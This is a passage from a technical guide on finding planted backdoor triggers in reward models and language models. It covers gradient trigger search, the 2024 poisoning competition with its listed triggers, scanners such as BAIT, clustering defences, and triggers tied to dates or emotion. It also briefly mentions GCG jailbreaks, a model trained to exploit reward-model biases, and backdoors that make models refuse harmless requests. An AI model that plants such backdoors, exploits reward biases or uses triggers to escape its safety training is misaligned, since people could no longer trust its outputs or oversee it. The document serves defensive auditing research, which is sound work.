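For longer strings, the usual method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Researchers developed it to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chat model to ignore its safety training. Adapted to a reward model, it works like this:

1. Start with a random string of, say, five tokens.
2. Calculate the gradient g of J with respect to the embedding at each position. A token's embedding e is the list of numbers that represents it inside the model.
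3. Estimate the effect of replacing token a with token b as g · (e_b − e_a), and keep the 256 most promising replacements for each position.
4. Test a random batch of 256 replacements on the preference pairs, keep the best resulting string, and repeat.

With 100 pairs, 300 rounds take about 15 million scorings, a little more than twice as many as the full one-token scan. But the estimate in the third step is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large change. If the backdoor responds only to its complete trigger, a string with two of the five tokens right scores no better than a random string, and the gradient gives no useful direction.

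Shen, Cheng and colleagues (*BAIT*, 2025) tried four searches of this kind, including GCG, on a Llama 2 7B model they had trained to produce a fixed sentence whenever it saw "Thunder rolls across the sky". None had recovered the trigger after 1,000 steps. Their problem was harder in one respect, because the searches also had to find the output sentence. In a reward model the effect is known and is a single number per response, so this failure doesn't rule out gradient search there. The search still has to find one string that works on many different prompts.

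### The 2024 competition

SPY Lab's 2024 competition tested trigger search on chat models. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes the set-up and lists every string that entrants submitted. The organisers trained five Llama 2 7B chat models on HH's harmlessness data, poisoning 25% of the data for each model with a different trigger. Another contest, the Trojan Detection Challenge, planted many triggers in each model.

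Entrants got all five models, 42,000 training pairs, 500 validation pairs and a reward model trained on unpoisoned data. They had to submit one string of 5 to 15 tokens for each chat model. The organisers added each string to about 2,300 private test prompts and scored the answers with the clean reward model, which gave lower scores to more harmful answers. A month before the deadline, the organisers revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

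Twelve teams submitted valid entries. The average rewards for the five models summed to 12.0 without any trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The top three teams scored −33.4, −29.7 and −20.4.

| Model | Planted trigger | Reward without trigger | Reward with planted trigger | Lowest reward from an entry | What entrants recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CalatheaOrnata | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | Nothing recognisable |
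| 2 | Digits and punctuation | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | Much of it, in the wrong order |
| 3 | SpyL4bb | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | "L4bb" |
| 4 | ILoveAppleJuice | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | The whole trigger |
| 5 | GlobalWarmingIsReal! | 1.8 | −7.5 | −7.3 | All but the exclamation mark |

The two best teams began with token embeddings instead of searching the whole vocabulary. Trigger tokens appear unusually often in poisoned data, so training should move their embeddings further than those of other tokens. The winning team, TML, compared each model with the other four and kept the tokens whose embeddings differed most in every comparison. This left 33 to 62 candidates for models 2 to 5 and 480 for model 1. The team then replaced one token at a time at random and kept any change that lowered the reward. A set of 33 candidates gives about 39 million possible five-token strings, while the full vocabulary gives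 about 3 × 10²².

Krystof Mitka, who came second, used a similar comparison and some guesswork. For model 5, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out, and he guessed that "Global" and "ing" would complete the phrase. He was the entrant who recovered the trigger for model 4 exactly. The third team, Cod, combined GCG steps with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters its best strings. This method did well on four models but hardly affected model 5.

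A strong backdoor can be hard to find. The trigger for model 1 had by far the largest effect, yet no entry resembled it. In model 4, TML found a string that shared no tokens with the planted trigger and drew even more harmful answers. TML had used gradients to steer that model away from its usual refusal message, so the string was closer to a jailbreak than to a recovered trigger.

Several conditions made the entrants' search easier. The poisoning rate was 25%, compared with at most 10% in Rando and Tramèr's original reward models, and the organisers list lower rates as an open question. Entrants could also compare five models that started from the same weights but had different triggers. An auditor would more often have only the base model to compare against, and only if its identity is known. Comparing the suspect model's embeddings with the base model's takes little compute and doesn't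 depend on either model's outputs, so it is a sensible first step.

Gradient search should be easier on a reward model than it was for the Cod team. Cod wanted to lower the reward of the chat model's answers but could not calculate a gradient through the generated text, so it raised the probability of harmful answers instead. A reward model's score depends directly on the trigger's embeddings, so its gradient can be calculated.

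The descriptions of SPY Lab's poisoned reward models omit the triggers, but the competition report probably lists these too. If the numbering matches, *competition reward trojan1* responds to "CalatheaOrnata" and *competition reward trojan5* to "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". A tester can check whether it does by measuring reversal rates on clean pairs. If it does, testers could try a search on strong backdoors with different triggers.

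### Narrowing the search with weight changes

Comparing embeddings fails if the developer kept them fixed during fine-tuning. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compares the early layers instead. Its method subtracts the base model's weights in those layers from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary, without running the suspect model.

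The raw measurements mostly reflect the base model. Token rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tuned models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore repeats the measurement on about five clean models fine-tuned from the same base and scores each token by how many standard deviations it is above the clean models' average. For a backdoor with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens.

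The method identified one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar doesn't claim that it works on models much above a billion parameters, and found that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. A negative result is therefore only weak evidence that a careful attacker hasn't planted a backdoor.

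The calculation doesn't require a model that writes text, so an auditor could apply it to a reward model, although Khilar tested it only on language models. The clean models don't have to share the suspect model's task, which makes them easier to find. If the auditor knew one token of a two-token trigger, trying each possible token before it and then after it would take 12.8 million scorings, compared with 2 × 10¹¹ for trying all two-token strings.

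### Planted triggers among other strings that work

The competition gave researchers planted triggers and other strings that had similar effects on the same models. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could distinguish the two by making small edits. They added a harmless phrase such as "Reply in English" after each string, or changed its capitalization and inserted special characters. They measured how much the reward changed on average.

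| Edit and type of string | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase added, planted trigger | 7% | 5% | 27% | 73% | 24% |
| Phrase added, other strings | 136% | 28% | 78% | 141% | 54% |
| Characters edited, planted trigger | 4% | 2% | 9% | 16% | 25% |
| Characters edited, other strings | 44% | 6% | 29% | 56% | 42% |

The planted triggers were more robust in every model. Ranking strings by robustness gave an AUC of 0.90 with added phrases and 0.84 with character edits. There were only five planted triggers, so both figures are very uncertain. A single cut-off wouldn't have worked for all five models, since the planted trigger in model 4 changed more than the average unplanted string in models 2 and 5.

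Percentage changes may exaggerate the difference. One team's string for model 5 had an average reward of −0.28, so a shift of 0.28 counts as a 100% change, but the same shift is less than 4% for the planted trigger, which had a reward of −7.5. Zero also has no special meaning on a reward scale. Someone using this test on a reward model should instead compare reversal rates before and after the edits.

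A large change after an added phrase can mean opposite things in different models. Bhasin and colleagues also studied models trained to produce a set sentence after a trigger, where they treated a large change as a sign of a real trigger. In the competition models, it suggested that the string had not been planted. An auditor would therefore have to try the test on reward models with known triggers to establish which result indicates a real one.

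ToxScreen, the benchmark by Hughes and colleagues, shows how common unplanted strings can be. It contains about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. None of the three gradient-based searches recovered a planted trigger, and they found general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

Trying tokens one by one worked better. The researchers added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and tested each candidate on about 150 prompts. The planted trigger had the highest success rate in 14 of 28 settings and was among the top three in 17. This was easier than a real search because the trigger was certain to be on the list and the researchers inserted each candidate in the position used during training.

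In the settings closest to a reward model, the language model labels a message "safe" or "unsafe". In three of the six models, the planted trigger made the model call 83% to 100% of harmful messages safe, and no candidate stood out this way in the matching clean models. But on Qwen3-4B, 97% of random candidates also changed the label, so ranking first was not evidence that a candidate had been planted. A reward model whose rankings flip under many ordinary words would pose the same problem. On OLMo-3-7B, the planted trigger ranked only 23rd.

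Hughes and colleagues tried to separate planted triggers from jailbreaks by looking at how the input and the weights interact. For a model that should refuse harmful requests, they first measure how far its activations point in the direction associated with refusal. They then calculate how much small changes to the input alter the effect that small changes to the weights would have on this measurement. The largest such effect is σ₁, a measure of curvature. For a candidate c, the score is:

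ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

A low ratio suggests that the candidate has disconnected refusal from the weights that normally produce it. Many jailbreaks make the model comply without lowering the ratio as much. In a post on the forum LessWrong before the full paper, Hughes, Xing and colleagues reported that a vocabulary scan combining curvature with the refusal measurement recovered 42% of planted triggers, while two gradient searches recovered none.

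The full paper uses curvature mainly as a filter. It keeps only candidates that succeed at least 30% of the time and have a ratio of at most 0.80. This removed most of the unplanted strings and kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, the plot behind this result averages the planted triggers into one point per model size, so it could hide individual misses. Elsewhere the paper gives the ratio cut-off as 0.70, so a user would have to choose a value by testing known cases.

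For a reward model, the auditor could use the gap between the two scores in place of the refusal measurement, and wouldn't need to estimate a refusal direction. It is unknown whether a planted reversal lowers this curvature.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) planted a second, known trigger in a backdoored language model and compared how each trigger changed the activations. The two planted triggers' effects resembled each other more than either resembled the effect of a GCG string, especially in the middle and later layers, even when all three led to nearly the same answer. The comparison used only 16 examples. An auditor could similarly plant a known reversal in a copy of the suspect reward model and check which candidate triggers change the activations in a similar way.

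### Scanners that rely on generated text

BAIT avoids searching for the trigger and looks for the text that it produces. Suppose a backdoored model always answers a triggered prompt with the same sentence. Training on that sentence makes each of its words a strong cue for the next, so supplying the first word can bring out the rest even without the trigger. BAIT proceeds as follows:

1. Take about 20 ordinary prompts and add one token from the vocabulary as the start of the answer.
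2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts and follow the most likely continuations.
3. Repeat with every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if some sequence remains highly probable whatever the prompt.

In tests on 153 language models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five other methods. It needs the model's next-token probabilities but not its weights. When Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft ran it on their own backdoored models, it detected between 43% and 92% of them, depending on the model family. On one family, it failed to finish within 24 hours.

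The Microsoft team's own scanner does recover triggers. It exploits the tendency of language models to memorise training examples, especially poisoned ones.

1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it generate text under 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes poisoned training examples.
2. Collect strings that recur in this output.
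3. Put each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and score it on three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the candidate, the model becomes more certain of its next words, and its answer differs from its usual one.
4. Test the ten best candidates and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed phrase and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The researchers designed it for fixed triggers and note that it could miss variable or context-dependent ones.

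Neither scanner runs on an ordinary reward model, because a scoring head produces no next-token probabilities for BAIT and no text for the Microsoft scanner to search. BAIT also depends on a fixed target sentence, and a backdoor that reverses the model's preferences doesn't have one.

The attention sign may not transfer either, even though a reward model still has attention. It was clearest when the trigger produced a fixed phrase, because the model could ignore the rest of the prompt, and weaker for insecure code, because the model still had to read the request. It could be weaker still for a reversal, which depends on the content of both responses, so the model probably has to use the trigger when it processes the response tokens.

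The memorised data may be easier to reach if the language model was trained on the poisoned prompts before its scoring head was added, as Rando and Tramèr's models were. If the developer has kept that intermediate model, an auditor can run the Microsoft scanner's first two steps on it and test the recurring strings on the reward model with J. Otherwise, the auditor could attach the base model's original output layer to the reward model and check whether it still produces readable text. Nobody appears to have tried this, and reward training may have changed the last layers too much for it to work. The auditor could also scan a chat model trained with the suspect reward model, but a weak backdoor may not have carried over to the chat model.

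## Several triggers, and triggers that are not a fixed string

An attacker can use more than one trigger. Rando and Tramèr's poisoned pairs all carried the same word, but preference data comes from many annotators, and two dishonest ones could independently plant different triggers. The standard methods all assume a single trigger. Activation clustering splits each group of examples in two, which allows for only one poisoned cluster. Spectral scoring projects every example onto one direction. Trigger search looks for the string with the largest effect, and an auditor who finds it may stop there.

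### Five triggers in the worked example

In the earlier worked example for spectral signatures, the clean variance is 4 along the largest natural direction and 1 along each trigger's shift, with 5% poisoning and shifts of length 12. One trigger adds 6.84 to the variance along its shift, for a total of 7.84. This is larger than 4, so the spectral method finds the trigger.

If the same poisoned examples are divided equally among five triggers with perpendicular shifts, each trigger has 1% of the class and adds about 0.01 × 144 = 1.44 to the variance along its own shift, for a total of about 2.44. The top direction is then the natural one, so the method misses all five triggers, even though the total amount of poison and the strength of each trigger are unchanged. A shift of about 7.9 was enough to detect one trigger, but five perpendicular triggers would each need a shift of about 17.3.

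If all five triggers shift the activations the same way, the poisoned examples form one group again and nothing is lost. In between, the result depends on the cosine similarity c between the shifts. For n triggers with equal shares, the variance that the poison adds along its average shift is:

ε(1 − ε)d² × (1 + (n − 1)c) / n

Here ε is the total poisoned share and d is the length of each shift. With five triggers, the total passes 4 when c is about 0.3.

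K-means with two clusters fails in a similar way. Splitting the clean examples into two halves along the natural direction lowers the average squared distance to the cluster centres by about 2.5, so k-means separates the poison only if that lowers the distance by more. When 5% of the class carries a single trigger, separating those examples lowers it by 6.84. With five perpendicular triggers, separating poison lowers it by at most about 1.4, so k-means splits the clean examples instead and scatters the poisoned ones across both clusters.

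| Triggers | Cosine similarity of shifts | Highest variance due to poison | Spectral score | Best saving from separating poison | K-means with k=2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 7.84 | Finds it | 6.84 | Finds it |
| 2 | 0 | 4.60 | Finds both | 3.51 | Finds only one |
| 3 | 0 | 3.40 | Misses all | 2.36 | Misses all |
| 5 | 0 | 2.44 | Misses all | 1.43 | Misses all |
| 5 | 0.3 | 4.01 | Borderline | 3.01 | Finds all |
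| 5 | 0.6 | 5.65 | Finds all | 4.65 | Finds all |
| 5 | 1 | 7.84 | Finds all | 6.84 | Finds all |

With two perpendicular triggers, k-means reduces the squared distance within clusters slightly more by separating one of them than by putting both in the same cluster. An auditor would find one real backdoor and delete its examples, but the model would still have the other backdoor.

### Whether different triggers share a representation

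Several triggers can work in one model. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024) tested ten kinds of trigger on image classifiers. Some coexisted, some overwrote others, and some activated another trigger's backdoor. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) planted three triggers in a language model, each in about 3% of the training data, and found that they didn't interfere with each other. The paper suggests that the triggers occupy separate regions of the model's internal space. Separate regions would be a problem for the spectral method, but the result doesn't show that they exist, since triggers that all fed into one shared mechanism could also coexist.

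*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* planted pairs of triggers in language models, all intended to make the model answer harmful requests, and measured the cosine similarity between the average activation shifts they caused at the last token. This similarity is the quantity that matters in the worked example. The triggers were inserted words, literary styles and sentence structures. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same kind and often 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different kinds. It varied much more in the early layers.

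Values like these are far above 0.3, so five such triggers would look almost like one. The paper also planted one known trigger and three unknown triggers of different kinds in Llama 3.1 8B, then trained the model to refuse requests containing the known one. The success rates of the unknown triggers fell from 83%, 96% and 66% to 0%, 3% and 0%.

The sharing seems to depend on what the triggers do. A known trigger that made the model insult the user did not reliably help remove one that made it answer harmful requests. Similar outputs may also explain some of the similarity in activations, as the paper acknowledges. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) gives that explanation for its own results, in which unknown backdoors moved closer to deliberately planted ones once the two produced similar responses. Even then, some unknown backdoors stayed apart unless training explicitly pulled the planted ones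 together.

### The shared-feature study

The broadest claim of a common mechanism comes from Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They studied text generators with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters from three model families. The backdoors had different effects: answering harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, repeating a threatening sentence, refusing to work without a password, giving unsafe advice to users in one country, and misjudging the sentiment of a review. Their search for shared features had three steps:

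1. Run the same triggered prompts through a clean model and a backdoored one, and convert the activations into sparse features.
2. Keep the ten features whose average activity differs most between the two models.
3. Repeat this for three backdoors and keep the features that appear in at least two of the three lists.

In Qwen3-8B, five features out of about 65,000 passed this test. Three random lists of ten would almost never share even one feature. However, the clean model was the base model before fine-tuning, so some of the five may respond to fine-tuning in general. A model fine-tuned on similar data without a trigger would have been a better comparison.

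Mahmoud and colleagues then suppressed one feature at a time and measured how much the backdoors weakened, including four that they hadn't used to choose the features. Suppressing the most widely effective feature reduced the success of the sentiment backdoor by 96%, the unsafe-advice backdoor by 79% and the refusal backdoor by 44%. Suppressing another feature stopped the refusal backdoor completely but had no effect on the sentiment one. The backdoors therefore share some features, but they don't all depend entirely on the same one.

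To detect triggered prompts, they trained a classifier on the ten features that changed most in the harmful-request backdoor, then applied it to the other backdoors without retraining. The table compares the published average AUROC with an average recalculated from their detailed results. The recalculation leaves out the harmful-request backdoor, which supplied the training examples, and adds a backdoor planted in Qwen3-8B by editing its weights directly.

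| Model | Published average | Average on other backdoors | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.784 | 0.722 | 0.523–0.895 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.677 | 0.672 | 0.549–0.823 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.662 | 0.675 | 0.516–0.899 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.740 | 0.725 | 0.636–0.823 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.807 | 0.792 | 0.665–0.867 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.601 | 0.558 | 0.288–0.982 |

Even these averages are somewhat generous, because the researchers trained two types of classifier and each published figure matches whichever did better on that model. The best single feature averaged from 0.697 to 0.868 and beat the classifier on every model except Gemma 3 4B, but someone facing an unknown backdoor wouldn't know which feature to pick.

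The paper also describes the training inconsistently. The main text says the classifier learned only from the harmful-request backdoor, while an appendix describes training on features from each backdoored model. The very low scores on Llama fit the first description better, because a classifier trained on the backdoor it is tested on should rarely do worse than guessing.

The shared features hardly helped with two kinds of backdoor. The classifier's AUROC was 0.523, close to chance, on the backdoor planted by weight editing. The other backdoor made Qwen3-8B favour Israel-related answers whenever the prompt gave a date in 2027, even for questions unrelated to its training data. None of the five shared features reliably controlled this behaviour. The two features that did were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

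Triggers that reverse a reward model's preferences all have the same objective, so they may be more alike than the backdoors in this study. But they don't lead to a common output, and a common output may be what made the triggers in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* so similar. A tester could check how alike they are by training a reward model with five known triggers and calculating the cosine similarities of their shifts at each layer. The standard methods would work best at the layers with the highest similarities.

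### Repairs and their costs

The most obvious fix is to use more clusters. In the worked example with five perpendicular triggers, the best solution with seven clusters puts each trigger in its own cluster and divides the clean examples between the other two. Giving a trigger its own cluster lowers the k-means objective by about 1.4, while a third clean cluster would lower it by only about 0.7. But k-means may settle on a worse solution if it starts from poor centres. A clean class would also split into seven, so a cluster's size would no longer be strong evidence of whether it contains poison. The auditor would have to read the examples in all seven clusters or retrain the model without each cluster in turn.

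Density-based clustering works without knowing how many triggers there are. CUBE keeps only the largest dense cluster for each label, so it would discard five poisoned clusters just as it would discard one. It would also discard any clean minority that forms its own cluster. Each trigger needs enough examples to form a dense region, which is a serious problem at low poisoning rates. If five triggers evenly split the 212 poisoned pairs in Rando and Tramèr's weakest models, each would have about 42. CUBE did little against a single trigger in about 21 training sentences.

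Using several singular vectors works very well in the example. The natural direction and the five shifts are the top six directions, so summing the squared projections on all six gives an average score of about 9 for clean examples and about 150 for poisoned ones. Real activations can have many more natural directions ranked ahead of the triggers. With 200 of them at a variance of 4, clean scores would average about 805 with a standard deviation of 80, and the poisoned examples' extra 141 would be much harder to detect.

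Whitening deals with this by reducing the variance of all the natural directions to 1, which leaves the triggers' directions with the largest variance, 2.44. SPECTRE combines whitening with a score that uses several directions, so it should handle several triggers. But in Hayase and colleagues' test with three trigger pixels, it missed nearly all the poison for some pairs of classes. If the network had already merged the clean and poisoned activations, as they suspected, no choice of directions could separate them.

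The auditor can also remove the highest-scoring examples, recalculate the main direction and repeat. In the example, the first two rounds remove mostly clean examples from the ends of the natural direction. If the activations are bell-shaped and each round removes 7.5% of the class, the variance in that direction falls from 4 to about 2.7 and then to 2.1. The triggers now have the highest variance, so the auditor starts to find them in the third round. By then the auditor has removed about 14% of the class, and 95% of those examples were clean.

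Rerunning makes more sense once the auditor has confirmed a trigger and deleted every pair that contains it. Retraining the reward model and repeating the whole check could then reveal a weaker trigger that the first one had hidden. Each round requires training another reward model, which takes a lot of compute at 7 billion parameters. Recalculating scores with whitening and several directions needs no retraining, so it is the sensible repair to try first. The support for using it on preference data still comes only from arithmetic and from results on images.

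Trigger search needs fewer changes to handle several triggers. A scan of single tokens scores every candidate separately, so the auditor can follow up all the tokens that stand out, not only the best one. A gradient search returns one string per run, so the auditor has to rerun it from different starting strings and exclude the tokens already found.

### A contest with a thousand triggers

Having many triggers to find didn't help entrants in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge identify the planted ones, even though more triggers give a search more chances to succeed. NeurIPS's description of the contest, *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (2023), mentions thousands of planted backdoors. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), one of the winning teams, give a lower count of 1,000 triggers in each model in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*. Each of 100 fixed outputs had ten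 triggers, most of them ordinary-looking phrases. The models were text generators with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

Entrants had far more information than an auditor normally would. They got the weights of each model before and after the backdoors were added, all 100 outputs, and the triggers for 20 of those outputs. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80.

The leading teams could make the models produce nearly every output. Straznickas and colleagues used an improved version of the gradient search GCG and needed an average of 17 seconds to find a string that worked. But the strings the teams found weren't the planted triggers. The contest scored how closely they matched the planted triggers in wording, and no team got more than 17%. Random text scored about 14% to 16% because it shared some words with the triggers by chance.

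The team also started searches from the planted triggers. In the smaller model, GCG kept only about 33% of them and replaced the rest with nearby strings that produced the output with higher probability. The organisers had trained the models to resist this kind of search, so ordinary backdoors may behave differently. Still, the planted trigger may not be the string that most strongly reverses a reward model's rankings.

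When the team searched for a trigger for one output, starting from the known trigger for an unrelated output was much faster than starting from random text, sometimes taking only one to three steps. This result is unexplained, but it fits the idea of a shared representation. An auditor who has found one trigger in a reward model could therefore start further searches from it, though the strings found this way may not be planted ones either.

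### Triggers that the model has generalised

Some triggers have no fixed wording. A distributional trigger is a property that many texts share, such as a tone or a topic, and a model can respond to examples of it that never appeared in training.

*PoisonBench* used dates as triggers. It trained chat models by direct preference optimisation on data in which every prompt stated the current year. Prompts with 2022 or 2023 had normal labels, while the 3% with 2024 or 2025 had labels that favoured less helpful responses. A separate reward model then scored the chat models' answers for helpfulness.

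| Year in the prompt | Use in training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 1.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | None | 63.0 | 62.7 |
| 2023 | Clean | 63.2 | 63.1 |
| 2024 | Poisoned | 27.5 | 18.8 |
| 2025 | Poisoned | 27.2 | 17.9 |
| 2026 | None | 28.2 | 18.7 |
| 2027 | None | 32.1 | 18.7 |

The models had apparently learned to respond to any year after 2023. A similar test with version numbers gave a weaker result for Llama. Llama's helpfulness score was 63.1 for version 0.9, 50.1 for version 1.1, which was in the poisoned data, and 56.3 for version 1.4, which was not.

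If a reward model generalises in the same way, an auditor who finds "2024" and deletes the pairs that contain it will leave behind the pairs that contain "2025". An auditor who finds a number, name or date that reverses rankings should therefore test its neighbours too. Neighbours also make poor controls. If the auditor uses "2027" as the control for "2024", both will reverse the rankings, and the effect may look like a general weakness instead of a backdoor.

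### Emotion as a trigger

*GREAT* tested the two standard methods on a distributional trigger. Its chat models gave harmful answers when a violent request came with an expression of anger. The defence tests used Llama 3.2 1B, with 10% of the preference data poisoned. The poisoned pairs contained 2,000 different angry messages, each used only two to four times. The table shows how often the backdoor worked after each defence.

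| Defence | Angry messages from training | New angry messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 75.8% |
| ONION word filter | 69.7% | 70.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 74.1% | 72.5% |
| Activation clustering | 76.4% | 75.2% |

Neither standard method made much difference, but the attack's success after filtering doesn't measure how many poisoned pairs the filter caught. A filter could remove half of them and still leave 5% of the data poisoned, which may be enough to keep the backdoor working. The results also can't show that the variety of the triggers caused the failure, because the spectral method failed too on Pathmanathan and colleagues' preference data, which had one fixed trigger.

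The success rates need a baseline. A model of the same size poisoned with SUDO, whose poisoned data contained no angry triggers, gave harmful answers to 41.5% of violent requests with new angry messages. Some of the 75.8% therefore probably reflects the requests and the general damage from poisoning rather than a response to anger.

*GREAT* also trained chat models with a separate reward model, using the same poisoned data. With 10% poisoning, new angry messages produced harmful answers 69.2% of the time in Gemma 2B and 75.4% in Llama 3.2 3B. The rates for models poisoned with SUDO were 46.3% and 49.4%. This suggests a reward model can learn an emotional trigger and pass it on to a chat model, though the paper doesn't report the reward models' own reversal rates.

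A distributional trigger such as anger may not split into many separate directions. If the network represents anger as one direction, 2,000 angry messages could all shift the activations in a similar way. A bigger problem is that clean prompts can also be angry. If a dataset has as many clean angry prompts as poisoned ones, half of the examples that score highest along that direction will be clean, and the auditor will have detected only anger, not the backdoor.

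An auditor who suspects a particular tone can still measure its effect on a reward model by rewriting the prompts of clean preference pairs in that tone, without changing what they ask for, and calculating the reversal rate. Each prompt needs several rewrites, since the trigger has no single wording, and a different tone can serve as the control. Nobody seems to have tested this procedure on a reward model with a known distributional trigger. In the *GREAT* experiment on language-model auditors, GPT-5.2 found more poisoned prompts, with fewer false alarms, when the researchers told it what kind of emotion to look for, which suggests that a good initial suspicion matters.

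### Searching for a concept

When the auditor has no suspicion, the search has to look for a concept instead of a string. In August 2025, andrq, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, tried this on language models based on Llama 3.1 8B. They assumed that the auditor knows what the backdoor makes the model do and wants to find out when it does it. Their simplest method works as follows:

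1. Take ordinary prompts and calculate how the activations at an earlier layer would have to change to make the backdoor's response more likely.
2. Compare that change with the features of a sparse autoencoder.
3. Read the descriptions of the features that match best, write prompts about those concepts and check whether the model gives the response.

They first used three toy backdoors, each with a fixed response. In one, the model refused to answer any prompt related to fruit, and the two best-matching features concerned fruit and harvests. Another was triggered only when the prompt mentioned both fruit and snow sports. The method found snow first, then fruit once the prompts mentioned snow.

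The third was a blind test: one researcher planted a backdoor, and another knew only the response. The second researcher used a related method, which learns a small set of features to activate, and worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language. The researcher took about ten minutes to get from the feature descriptions to a working prompt.

The responses in these tests were related to the triggers, which gave the method a hint. For example, the fruit model refused by saying that it didn't like fruit. The method still found the fruit trigger when the researchers gave it only the words "I won't answer". In an informal test with a less related response, they found prompts that set off the backdoor but did not find the concept they had planted.

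The methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Working backwards from a warning about bananas, the researchers found changes to the activations that produced it, but none that they could recognise as representing peanuts. They had similar trouble with an ordinary Llama model when they tried to work back from the names of two moons to Mars. A feature related to Mars appeared among the top ten at only one of the three layers they tried, alongside features for unrelated things such as clothing and garbage.

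One reason the same idea may suit a reward model is that the auditor can look for reversed rankings without guessing the backdoor's exact response. The calculation could replace the probability of a response with J, the negative of the average reward margin. In the constructed example where the reward is q(1 − 2t), J is 4t − 2, so its gradient points towards the trigger even when no trigger is present. But a real backdoor may respond only once most of the trigger is present, in which case ordinary prompts would give no useful gradient. The auditor would also need a sparse autoencoder for the reward model, with features described well enough to turn into test prompts.

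## Telling a planted trigger from a false alarm

When poisoned pairs are rare, even a good detector's flags are mostly wrong, as the estimate for the SUDO detector showed. If 500 of 100,000 preference pairs (0.5%) are poisoned, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the clean pairs produces 450 true flags and 4,975 false ones, so only 8.3% of its flags are correct.

If two checks have the same error rates and make their mistakes independently, running the second on the flagged pairs would keep 405 poisoned pairs and about 249 clean ones, raising the share of correct flags to 62%. If both react to long prompts and the second check also flags half of the first one's false alarms, the share is only 14%. Clustering and spectral scores calculated from the same activations could easily share false alarms in this way.

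A reward model trained on clean data is a more independent second check because it tests the labels, but it is weaker. At the 73% accuracy assumed earlier, it raises the share of correct flags from 8.3% to about 20%.

Low accuracy matters less if the user only wants to clean the data. Deleting all 5,425 flagged pairs removes 90% of the poisoned pairs and 5% of the clean ones. Rejecting a model or accusing an annotator requires much stronger evidence.

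### Ordinary features that change rankings

A reward model's rankings can depend on a feature of the text that nobody planted. RM-Bench, a test of reward models, measures this effect for style. The better response has the more elaborate style in the easy pairs and the plainer style in the hard pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs that several public models ranked correctly, as reported in *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

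| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

The first model has no known backdoor, yet it scored 42.1% on the hard pairs, which is worse than chance. Rando and Tramèr's 7B model scored almost the same, 42.5%, with SUDO in the prompt after training on 212 poisoned pairs. The test pairs were different, but low accuracy when some feature is present is not enough to show poisoning.

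Text in the prompt can have a similar effect. Fein and colleagues took questions where a reward model scored the right answer highest, then added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The five models they tested then preferred the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time. Adding any text at all may account for some of this, since even when the user suggested the right answer, the models no longer scored it highest in 0.4% to 40% of cases. In another test, putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

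The last model in the table resists the influence of style well, but Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found stranger preferences in it using an automated search, described in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. On questions about politics, it often scored a response higher when the words had three spaces between them. It also rewarded invented details about events that never happened. It preferred lists when users asked for how-to guides, but not across a broad mix of prompts. An auditor could mistake a preference like that for a backdoor triggered by a topic.

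In Anthropic's 2025 study *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented 52 reward-model biases that would look even more suspicious, such as higher scores for recipes that contain chocolate. They taught a chat model about the biases through made-up documents and trained it to exploit most of them. The study shows how auditors work, but it gives no evidence of how common such biases are in real reward models.

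### Knowing what harm to look for

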